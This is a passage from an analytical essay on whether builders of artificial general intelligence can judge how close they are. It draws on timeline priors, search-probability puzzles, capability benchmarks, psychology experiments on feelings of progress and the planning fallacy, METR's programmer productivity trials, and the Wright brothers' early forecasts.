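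Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that, before any tries, the chance of success on each try seems equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After *N* failures, the chance of success on the next try is then 1/(*N* + 2). Davidson counts each year from the founding of AI research in 1956 as a try. The 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021.

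Under the same rule, the chance of failing for another *m* years is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1 + *m*), which falls to one half when *m* = *N* + 1. After 10 failed years, AGI has an even chance of taking more than 11 further years, and after 64, more than 65. So with each failed year, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves two years later. A forecaster who follows the rule correctly gets steadily more pessimistic until AGI arrives.

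Davidson considers this version too crude, mainly because it implies a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year. He prefers a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the 64 failures lower it only to 1 in 364, since someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from the first 64 years. The results also depend on what counts as a try. In his central estimates, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if the tries are calendar years and 15% if they are increases in computing power, because he expected companies to use much more of it. His overall estimate, in 2021, was 8%.

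Critics have questioned the assumption of a constant chance. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people tried, because too many of the prerequisites were missing. But by the time Edison's team was testing one plant fiber after another as a filament, the next fiber may have been about as promising as the last. A long series of steps can therefore include stretches where the chance of success stays constant. If the last stretch before AGI is like this, the builders can have watched the distance shrink for decades and still get no sign, during that stretch, of how much remains.

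Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several achievements, pursued in parallel or one after another. These make early success much less likely but give similar figures for 2036, because Davidson doesn't assume anything about how many of the achievements researchers had completed by 2020. Someone who knows only how many years have passed without success can't tell whether one step remains or five.

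### Eight drawers

Unlike the die player, who is sure to roll a 1 eventually, a builder might be pursuing an approach that can't produce AGI.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) includes a puzzle that covers this case. Someone is looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that their assistant put it in one of the desk's eight drawers, each equally likely. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. After each empty drawer, how likely is the letter to be in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

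The easiest way to find the answer is to imagine two extra locked drawers that stand for everywhere else, which makes ten equally likely places. After one drawer turns out to be empty, nine places remain, seven of them in the desk. Each further empty drawer lowers both numbers by one.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
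| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In general, suppose a desk has *n* drawers and the chance that it contains the item is *L* at the start. After *i* drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the item is in the desk is (*n* − *i*)*L* / (*n* − *iL*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L* / (*n* − *iL*). With each empty drawer, the chance for the desk falls and the chance for the next drawer rises.

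The same reasoning applies if the drawers are eight methods that might produce AGI and the builder thinks there is a 20% chance that none of them will. After seven failures, the builder should be more hopeful about the next method than ever before, but less hopeful about the project. Someone who asks "Are you close?" could reasonably get either answer. Even at this point, a builder who feels that the eighth method must work has a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

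A builder who has no doubts will react differently. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. A thief breaks the others one by one, and Holmes finally smashes the last. If Holmes is certain of his deduction, each empty bust raises the chance he gives to the next one, from one in six at the start to certainty at the last. Holmes is right, but a builder who is equally certain about a method that can't work would also feel closer and closer to AGI for as long as there was anything left to try.

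The rise in the second column depends on the drawers being equally likely, but sensible builders try their best idea first. Suppose a builder has three ideas, with 40%, 20% and 10% chances of working, and a 30% chance that all three are wrong. After the first fails, the second has a 33% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 25% chance. This builder's hope for the next attempt falls along with their hope for the project. So people can't tell how a search is going from a builder's rising or falling mood unless they also know the order in which the builder is trying ideas.

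People find even the simple version hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students questions like these, about the desk or about a late-night bus that may have stopped running, and none gave the right numbers. Only 12 gave answers in which the chance that the whole search succeeds falls while the chance that the next attempt succeeds rises. Many kept one of the two chances fixed, as though it were a property of the desk. When the researchers redrew the desk with two real locked drawers, 18 of another 54 students solved it. All 54 then got the bus problem wrong, although the mathematics is the same. AI researchers have more training in probability than these students did, but they would also have to recognize their own project as a problem of this kind.

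A company's persistence after many failures may be rational, but it doesn't show outsiders that the company is close to success. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. In the model, if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before success, even though success may never come. The desk puzzle suggests why. If opening a drawer was worth the effort when the chance of success was 10%, it is worth the same effort when the chance is 17% or 33%.

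### Parts that work only together

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) gave builders with a list of steps a reason to expect that a system with most of the parts would not do most of what an AGI can do. Goertzel was then developing OpenCog, a system meant to reach AGI by combining several kinds of memory and learning.

Researchers could more or less agree on tests for a finished AGI, such as having a robot earn a university degree, but not on any test for being halfway there. One proposed test, the coffee test, required a machine to go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers thought only a system well on its way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program could do it with the right tricks. The only way to settle this was for many people to try hard to pass the test for a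 long time.

Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that the difficulty might lie in intelligence itself. In their example, an AGI with all ten of the components it needs has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They call this interdependence "cognitive synergy". They don't believe there is a real list of ten, and they expect many different sets of components would work, but they think each set would behave roughly like this.

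Their "tricky" version adds a second assumption, that for any task, somebody can write a fairly simple program that does it better than six of the ten components would. This is plausible if a part that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If the assumption holds, a builder with more than half of an AGI would get worse results on every task than people who are not building one. Goertzel and Wigmore say that two thirds of an AGI may be of little use, just as two thirds of a brain may be.

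A reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment recognized the pattern from patients with brain injuries. Working memory depends on several brain areas working together, so damage to any of them can impair it. A test can reliably show that a patient plans badly, but it is much harder to tell from the result which area has failed.

A formula can illustrate the idea, though it is not part of their argument. In it, each of the ten components has a quality between 0 and 1, and the performance of the whole is the product of those ten qualities.

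| Quality of every component | Performance of the whole |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Improving every component from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a lot of work, but somebody who tests only the whole system will find it still nearly useless. The much smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 takes the whole system from 0.11 to 0.60.

The builder is in a better position, because they can test the components one at a time and watch each go from 0.5 to 0.8. If this kind of search is the right one, builders may know a good deal about how close they are while outside tests show almost nothing. Goertzel accepted in the discussion that a builder can measure progress within an approach in a way that makes sense if the approach is right, which is a large assumption. If the system needs an eleventh component that nobody has thought of, that component's quality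 is 0, so the product is 0 and high readings on the other ten don't show how close the builder is.

Richard Loosemore thought the problem was more fundamental. He pictured two spaces, one of possible designs and one of possible behaviors. Builders hope that slightly better behavior requires only a slightly different design. Loosemore expected that in many places it would require an enormous change, perhaps one nobody could find. A project would work fairly well, then stop improving, and nobody on it would know why. He called this a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap. He advised staying near the design of the human brain, where evolution had presumably found a region with fewer traps. Goertzel was more optimistic that careful analysis could find designs that worked. If Loosemore was right, a system could behave almost like an AGI while its design was still very far from an AGI's.

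One objection is that this argument gives builders an excuse for having no results. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated it, writing that they would love to have a good test, not least to convince skeptics and funders, and would celebrate if someone found one. Still, under their hypothesis, a project with six of the ten components would have poor results, and so would a project that was making no progress. Poor results therefore can't count for or against such a project, and an investor has only the builder's word to go on.

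Goertzel predicted that if testers gave AI systems a wide variety of tasks that nobody knew in advance, most would-be AGIs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their scores would then jump, and improve steadily after that.

### AI development since 2020

Unlike two thirds of a brain, the best-known AI systems of recent years have been useful at every stage of their development. Chatbots could write code, translate and answer exam questions while they still lacked abilities that their own makers considered essential, such as continuous learning. This counts against the strong form of the synergy hypothesis, at least for this way of building AI. A defender could say that the jump came early, around the time of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and that progress since then has been steady, as Goertzel expected. Or the jump may still be ahead, when someone adds the missing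 parts. Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement came from combining language models with other software, such as code interpreters. If so, adding parts already matters a good deal.

The lengths of the tasks that models can do offer a rough check on the idea that performance is a product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's finding that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. If the longer task were just a chain of nearly 11 independent 27-minute tasks, the model would complete it only about 9% of the time, rather than half. Its performance therefore falls more gently than a simple product would, perhaps because it corrects some of its mistakes, or because some long tasks are easy for a machine throughout.

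On the face of it, a list of steps fits best, but the steps include at least one new idea that more than doubled the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by only 6 points a year. Scaling laws had already made one ingredient of this progress predictable, but someone who had extended the earlier line would have missed the change in pace.

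Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the straightness of such a line means very little. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on the index is always the same amount of improvement. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks apart, the index rose by a modest 5 points, while METR's time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. If every extra hour counted equally, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same, apart from their vertical axes.

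He also points out that people design new tests to tell current models apart. If progress slowed while the tests became more finely graded, the line could stay straight. Any change of scale would probably leave the models in the same order, so the later ones really are better. But a builder can't measure the remaining distance without knowing how large the steps are and having an agreed finish line.

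None of these charts rules out a memoryless search. A company could be steadily improving its models while it waits for a different kind of idea, and the test results would look much the same until that idea came.

### What a builder could write down

Builders who want to know which kind of search they are in could start by keeping a dated list of everything that seems to be missing. After a year, they would count the items they had closed and the new ones they had added. If they closed eight and added two, *q* is about 0.25 and the list is a fair guide to the work left. If they closed eight and added nine, *q* is about 1.1 and the length of the list is not a reliable guide. The list would also show whether they were running out of untried methods, as in the desk puzzle.

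The builders could look for synergy by removing one component at a time and measuring how much worse the system gets. They could also track how much an improvement of a fixed size raises the whole system's performance. In the product example, raising one component from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 2 points out of 100 when the other nine are at 0.8, and almost 10 points when they are at 0.95. If improvements of the same size kept bringing larger gains on a fixed set of tasks, that would be a real sign that the builders were close, and it would appear before the end. It would be less useful to outsiders because they don't know how large each improvement was.

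Memoryless searches are the hardest to identify. The builder could check whether past breakthroughs became more likely as the time since the previous one grew, but this would take dozens of comparable breakthroughs, and nobody has had that many since 2020.

Real projects probably mix these kinds of search, and a mixture can be misleading in its own way. Suppose a company has 24 months of familiar work left, mostly building data centers and training larger models. It also needs one new idea, which its researchers look for at the same time, with a 5% chance each month of finding it. There is a 71% chance that they find it within the 24 months, in which case AGI arrives on schedule. In the other 29% of cases, the company finishes the familiar work and should expect to wait another 20 months for the idea. Managers who know from the start that an idea is missing can expect about 30 months in all,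 but those who don't will feel sure of the 24-month date and see no sign of a problem in the schedule until the 24 months are up.

METR looked for such obstacles when it examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae, it found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. METR added that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

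## Experiments on whether people can judge their own progress

Even when the remaining distance to AGI is observable, builders still have to judge it correctly. Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own progress, mostly with puzzles that take a few minutes and sometimes with projects that take months. These tasks are easier to study than AGI because the experimenter can check afterward how close each person was.

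### Getting warmer

In 1986 the psychologist Janet Metcalfe had people work on anagrams and on puzzles thought to require a sudden insight, and asked them to rate every ten seconds, on a ten-point scale, how close they felt to the answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) report in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* that in 78% of the cases where people got the right answer, their rating had risen by no more than one point beforehand. If a larger rise counts as feeling close, people felt close before only 22% of their correct answers.

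Metcalfe had not included any step-by-step problems for comparison, so she and Wiebe ran two more experiments. In the first, 26 volunteers each tried five insight puzzles and five step-by-step ones. One insight puzzle asked how a prisoner in a tower, whose rope was half as long as he needed, could escape by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The answer is that he split the rope lengthwise. A typical step-by-step puzzle was to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Every 15 seconds, the volunteers marked a line that ran from cold to hot. Their ratings tended to rise gradually on the step-by-step puzzles and jump at the end on the insight puzzles. But only 19 people gave usable ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant on a conventional two-sided test.

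The second experiment, with 73 students, compared insight puzzles with school algebra and gave a much clearer result. In the last minute before a correct answer, the students' warmth ratings rose gradually on the algebra and barely moved on the insight puzzles.

The students had also ranked five problems of each kind beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve them. Among pairs of problems where a student later solved only one, the student had ranked that one higher about 70% of the time for algebra and 54% for insight puzzles, which is hardly better than chance. They were overconfident about both kinds, expecting to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solving 55%, and expecting to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solving 34%.

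Metcalfe and Wiebe then ranked the problems by how many students had solved them. This ranking was right for about 80% of the algebra pairs and 88% of the insight pairs. Someone who knew only how the rest of the class had done could therefore predict better than the student which puzzles that student would solve. These were ideal conditions for the outside view, because dozens of people had attempted the same problem.

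Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no good definition of an insight problem and had mostly relied on other researchers' labels. They suggested using the warmth ratings themselves, so that a problem would count as an insight problem for a person if their warmth stayed flat and then jumped. That would make it true by definition that nobody feels an insight coming, and people couldn't classify a problem until they had solved it. A builder who feels far from a solution can't tell from that feeling whether the crucial idea is about to come.

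### Warm and wrong

In *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986), Metcalfe also found that people's ratings of how close they felt to a solution rose more steadily before wrong answers than before right ones.

Another of the puzzles suggests how this could happen. Water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover it completely on day 60, and the question is when they covered half of it. The answer is day 59, which people find almost at once if they notice the doubling. Someone who assumes steady growth can work toward day 30 and feel surer with each step. Their warmth grows because their reasoning is consistent, apart from the wrong assumption at the start. Metcalfe and Wiebe thought the pattern might instead come from how people decide to answer. For instance, a person running out of time may gradually convince themselves that their best candidate is right.

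Either explanation would count against the accuracy claim, since a builder with a mistaken theory of intelligence could feel steadily closer to AGI for years. But there is little evidence for the effect. The best-known recent study of warmth left out wrong answers, so its results can't show whether the effect exists.

In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (2018), Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues gave 36 adults word riddles such as "power, shoe, radish", where the answer is a word that goes with all three ("horse"). Every five or six seconds, the participants rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to the answer, from 0 to 4. After each riddle, they reported whether they had felt an "aha!". Warmth rose by 2.6 points over the last three ratings when they had felt one and by 1.4 points when they had not. On riddles they never solved, warmth stayed between 0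 and 1.

These results support the claim that people are aware of their progress somewhat more than Metcalfe's did. People felt the answer coming, even when it came as an insight, but only in roughly the last ten seconds of a search that lasted up to thirty seconds. The figures also leave out every riddle that someone solved too quickly to give three ratings, which was most of them.

In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) asked 51 people to work out how 32 filmed magic tricks were done. Warmth ratings followed the same course whether or not people said they had solved a trick by insight. Kizilirmak and colleagues point out that only 29% of the solutions in that experiment came with an "aha!", compared with roughly three quarters in their own, and that the two teams defined the feeling differently for their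 participants. The sudden jump in warmth is therefore less well established than textbook accounts of Metcalfe's work suggest, and it may depend a good deal on the kind of puzzle.

People may not notice when they are stuck on a problem. According to *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, there is growing evidence that people report fewer dead ends than researchers can see in their behavior.

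### Whether an "aha!" can be trusted

Other researchers have found that answers are more likely to be right when they come with an "aha!" *Gestalt’s Perspective on Insight* lists this result for word puzzles, anagrams, picture puzzles, line drawings and magic tricks. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* suggests that this only seems to contradict Metcalfe's finding about wrong answers, because people rate their warmth before they have an answer and their "aha!" afterward. Someone who already has a candidate answer can compare it with the question, and feels good when it fits well.

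Builders who want to know how close they are to AGI don't yet have an answer to judge, so the warmth ratings are more relevant to them than the "aha!". The support for the "aha!" is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *How and When?* notes that in one influential study, people gave wrong answers to only 6.3% of one type of puzzle and 2.4% of another, which leaves few errors to learn from.

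Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, had many more errors to work with. They gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving coins or matchsticks, and most of the answers were wrong. The students rated each "aha!" from 1 to 5. On a puzzle about turning a triangle of coins upside down, correct answers averaged 3.6 and wrong ones 2.3. On one of the matchstick puzzles the difference was only 2.5 against 2.1. The ratings were highest when the student's very first move had been correct, and lower when they had started wrong and changed their approach. Wiley and Miller conclude that people probably infer the feeling from how easily an answer came and how pleased they are with it. (They can't rule out that some students had already changed their approach before they reported a first move.)

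A feeling of insight about one thing can also make people more inclined to believe another. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged claims such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with a key word scrambled. People who had unscrambled the word were more inclined to believe the claim, whether or not it was true, especially if solving the anagram had given them an "aha!". If AI researchers make the same mistake, the satisfaction of fixing a stubborn fault in a model could make them more inclined to believe that AGI is near.

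McGuinness and colleagues also studied ideas from people's work by reanalyzing diaries kept by 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Each day for two weeks, the participants had recorded their most creative idea, noted whether it felt like an "aha!", and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. They rated the ideas again six months later.

| | Rating at the time | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
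| Writers, "aha!" ideas | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Writers, other ideas | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Physicists, "aha!" ideas | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The advantage of "aha!" ideas shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3 among the writers, but only from 0.8 to about 0.7 among the physicists. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists mostly work on problems with a definite answer, so they can use their knowledge to judge whether an idea fits, whereas a story can succeed in many ways and its author has to wait for readers to judge it. But only the people who had the ideas rated them, so the physicists may have stayed fond of theirs.

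On this account, an AI researcher is like the physicists when judging whether a change improves a model's test results, but closer to the writers when judging whether the change is a step toward AGI. The same "aha!" may well be trustworthy about test results but not about progress toward AGI.

### Students and their theses

Feelings about a riddle last seconds, but most claims about AGI concern months or years. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, reports the best-known experiments on that longer timescale. The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own project to finish faster than similar projects usually have.

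In one study, 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis predicted when they would hand it in. On average they predicted 34 days but took about 56, and only about 30% met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then.

The students who predicted a shorter time generally did finish sooner. Like the algebra students, who knew roughly which problems they could do, they knew roughly where they stood relative to one another, but most of them finished later than they had predicted.

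To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while they predicted how long a project would take. The participants talked mostly about their plans for the project and hardly ever about how long earlier projects had taken. When researchers asked about earlier delays, people tended to blame something unlikely to happen again, such as a broken computer. Each explanation may have been true, but another project will have its own unlikely problem, and people leave it out of their plans because they don't know what it will be.

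Unlike people predicting their own work, who guessed too early, observers tended to guess too late when Buehler and colleagues gave them information about someone else's assignment and asked when that person would finish.

### Asking how similar projects went

Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their past helps them predict when they will finish a task. The participants were students who had a short computer assignment to complete. About 30% of those who only made a prediction finished by the date they gave, and asking students to recall similar assignments made little difference. Another group had to recall when they usually finished and then describe how this assignment could turn out the same way. About 60% of that group finished by the date they gave. People seem to need to apply their record to the current task, which they don't do automatically.

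The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had seen the same thing in the 1970s, when he was working with a team in Israel on a new school curriculum. Everyone on the team privately estimated how long it would take to finish, and the answers were all around two years. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, about other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and took about eight years in all.

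Planners have turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. They look at how far finished projects of the same type overran and use that to adjust the new estimate. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who did much to develop the method, describes an early use in 2004 on Edinburgh's tram line. The promoters expected the line to cost about £320 million. Based on earlier projects, they would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line cost £776 million, even though it was shorter than planned. The adjusted estimate was closer than the promoters' but still far too low. One case doesn't discredit a method that allows a 20% chance of overspending, but good tests are rare because the same project can't be repeated with a different forecast.

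The method also depends on written records. In a 2005 review, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued that people underestimate how long tasks will take partly because they remember earlier ones as shorter than they were. If so, even someone who carefully consults their memory will repeat the error. There is no record of finished AGI projects, so anyone who wants an outside view has to base it on other projects that differ in important ways.

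### Programmers and their tools

The students in these experiments were mostly amateurs at the task, but METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can do, ran a trial with experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public software projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to be done with AI allowed or forbidden.

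For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the average results work out like this.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterward they believed it had saved 20%, but it had actually made them 19% slower. The evidence against their belief came from times they had recorded themselves. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

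They were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. As with the theses, people could tell which jobs were bigger but misjudged something that affected all of them.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have thought the work took less time because it felt easier, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether the programmers were accepting slower work in exchange for less effort.

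Outsiders made even worse predictions. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time the work took by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. Outsiders' forecasts are not much help without a record of how similar cases turned out, and in early 2025 there was hardly any such record for expert programmers working on their own projects.

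Critics have mostly questioned the size of the slowdown. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks are averaged. With a method better suited to such a small group, the uncertainty range for the 19% figure just includes zero, so AI may not have slowed the programmers. Even then, they would have overestimated the time saved by about 20 percentage points, because no plausible reading of the data gives the saving they reported. Lijo also shows that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

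One of the participants raised a more awkward objection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, the programmer recalls keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI, and leaving out large open-ended ones because they were hard to describe. AI may have helped most with these tasks. If some programmers were thinking of their other work when they gave their estimates, they were less wrong than they appear.

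People sometimes underestimate their gains too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance programmers wrote a small, self-contained program with GitHub Copilot. They finished 56% faster than programmers without it, but estimated their own gain at only about 35%. These experiments therefore don't support correcting people's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

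### What changed in 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, but many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

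AI now cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before (range 38% less to 9% more), and by 4% for the 47 new ones, with a range that also included zero. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because the tasks people expected AI to help with most were missing. It thinks programmers in early 2026 were likely benefiting more from AI than a year earlier.

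The returning programmers' 18% is very close to the 20% that the original group wrongly believed they were saving a year earlier. This may be a coincidence, and the range around the 18% is wide, but it shows how someone can be wrong about the present and roughly right about where things are heading. A builder who says that AGI is almost here could make the same kind of error, and people might later credit them with foresight.

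The follow-up's published results don't show whether programmers have become better at judging their own speed. A separate survey by METR (2026) provides limited evidence. Between February and April, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI helped them. They typically said they worked three times as fast, but their typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans toward the view that knowing about the trial made them more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious. METR also examined the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains. It found public work from only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

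*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the wider research, reports a similar gap. The most and least favorable figures for AI-assisted programming differ by roughly 70 percentage points. The highest figures come from people's own reports and vendors' claims, and the lowest come from independent measurements.

### The claim that the unskilled overrate themselves

The programmers in METR's study were experts, so their mistake doesn't fit the popular idea that overconfidence is mainly a problem among incompetent people. That idea comes from a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, which found that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of logic, grammar and humor thought they were above average. If the idea were right, people judging AGI projects could trust the builders with the best record.

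However, much of the pattern would appear even if skill had nothing to do with self-knowledge. Suppose everyone guesses that they did better than 65% of people. Those in the bottom quarter, who on average beat about 12%, would overrate themselves by more than 50 points, while those in the top quarter would underrate themselves by more than 20. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods that avoid this problem and found little sign that less intelligent people judged their own intelligence less accurately. The effect may exist for some skills, but it is too doubtful to help decide which builders to believe.

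### From minutes to decades

None of these tasks is much like building AGI. A student with a puzzle knows that it has an answer and that other people have found it within minutes. An honors student knows what a finished thesis looks like and that most students finish one. It would therefore be a mistake to lengthen an AI company's forecast in proportion to the overrun of the honors students, who took 56 days instead of 34. That would turn a forecast of ten years into sixteen and a half, which sounds precise but depends on the project succeeding, and two fifths of the curriculum teams the expert knew of never finished.

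Builders have years to notice what a student might miss in four minutes. They also have colleagues who can check their reasoning, and test results that don't depend on anyone's mood. But they have less chance to learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters become well calibrated partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. The programmers in METR's trial finished 246 tasks without discovering their error, because their ordinary work gave them no way to see it. Someone who predicts AGI in ten years must wait ten years for a single result, and may have changed the prediction several times by then.

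On familiar kinds of work, people were fairly good at saying which of several jobs would take longer, but much worse at saying how long any of them would take. This probably holds for builders of artificial general intelligence too, so a builder's opinion that better memory will come before reliable long-term planning may deserve more trust than the date they give for either. But the finding applies only to the parts of the work that resemble algebra. If a missing piece needs a new idea, the results from Metcalfe and Wiebe's students suggest that builders may not be able to say whether it will be harder or easier than the rest.

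It is harder to say whether builders are likely to overestimate or underestimate how close they are. The thesis writers thought they were closer to finishing than they were, while most of Metcalfe's successful solvers felt no closer to the answer just before they found it. AGI research involves both long stretches of planned work and occasional new ideas, so a team could easily be too optimistic about its schedule and also fail to notice that the decisive idea was a week away.

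A proper experiment would follow dozens of ambitious research programs for several decades, including ones that fail, and ask the people in them every year how close they feel to succeeding. Nobody has done this. The closest substitute is what earlier inventors and scientists happened to write down before they knew whether they would succeed.

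## What the makers of earlier breakthroughs believed beforehand

Two remarks often come up in arguments about whether builders can tell how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright supposedly said that people would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi supposedly dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility", and he started the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay made both stories well known among people who think about AI. Both stories are roughly true, but each man lacked a particular fact when he spoke and learned it within four months.

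Whether Wright and Fermi were close depends on how many years count as close. Neither was close by the two-year standard in OpenAI's Charter, since Wright had two years and four months to go and Fermi had three years and ten months. About five years seems a fairer limit for inventions of this size, and by that standard both were close without knowing it.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces this admission to a speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He added that the mistake had made him avoid predictions ever since.

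This is first-hand evidence, but it is a prizewinner's self-deprecating joke, made seven years after the event. The number is doubtful. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* says Wilbur thought people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. The accounts do agree that Wilbur was pessimistic as the brothers went home from Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in late August. *Flying* quotes his later recollection that they doubted they would ever resume their experiments.

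Wilbur Wright had not given up making predictions. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also made fun of three rivals in France who, two years earlier, had predicted that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. Wright was right that they had been far too optimistic, but he underestimated the competition. That same month Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometer in France, and in 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel.

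What Wright lacked in August 1901 was mainly a correct number. The brothers calculated in advance how much a wing should lift:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × a figure for the wing's shape and angle

The Wright brothers took the lift coefficient in their formula from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, and the air-pressure constant *k*, 0.005, from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. Their 1901 glider lifted far less than the formula predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and tested some 200 miniature wings. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had found that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that Smeaton's number was wrong. Their own value was about 0.0033, so Smeaton's had overstated lift by about half. They also learned that long, narrow wings with a shallower curve worked better.

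Wright despaired less than four months before he had the data for a wing that would work. In between, he told engineers in a Chicago lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved balance and steering. Only weeks after predicting that flight was decades away, he thought only one problem remained, and he was wrong about that because the wings still needed work.

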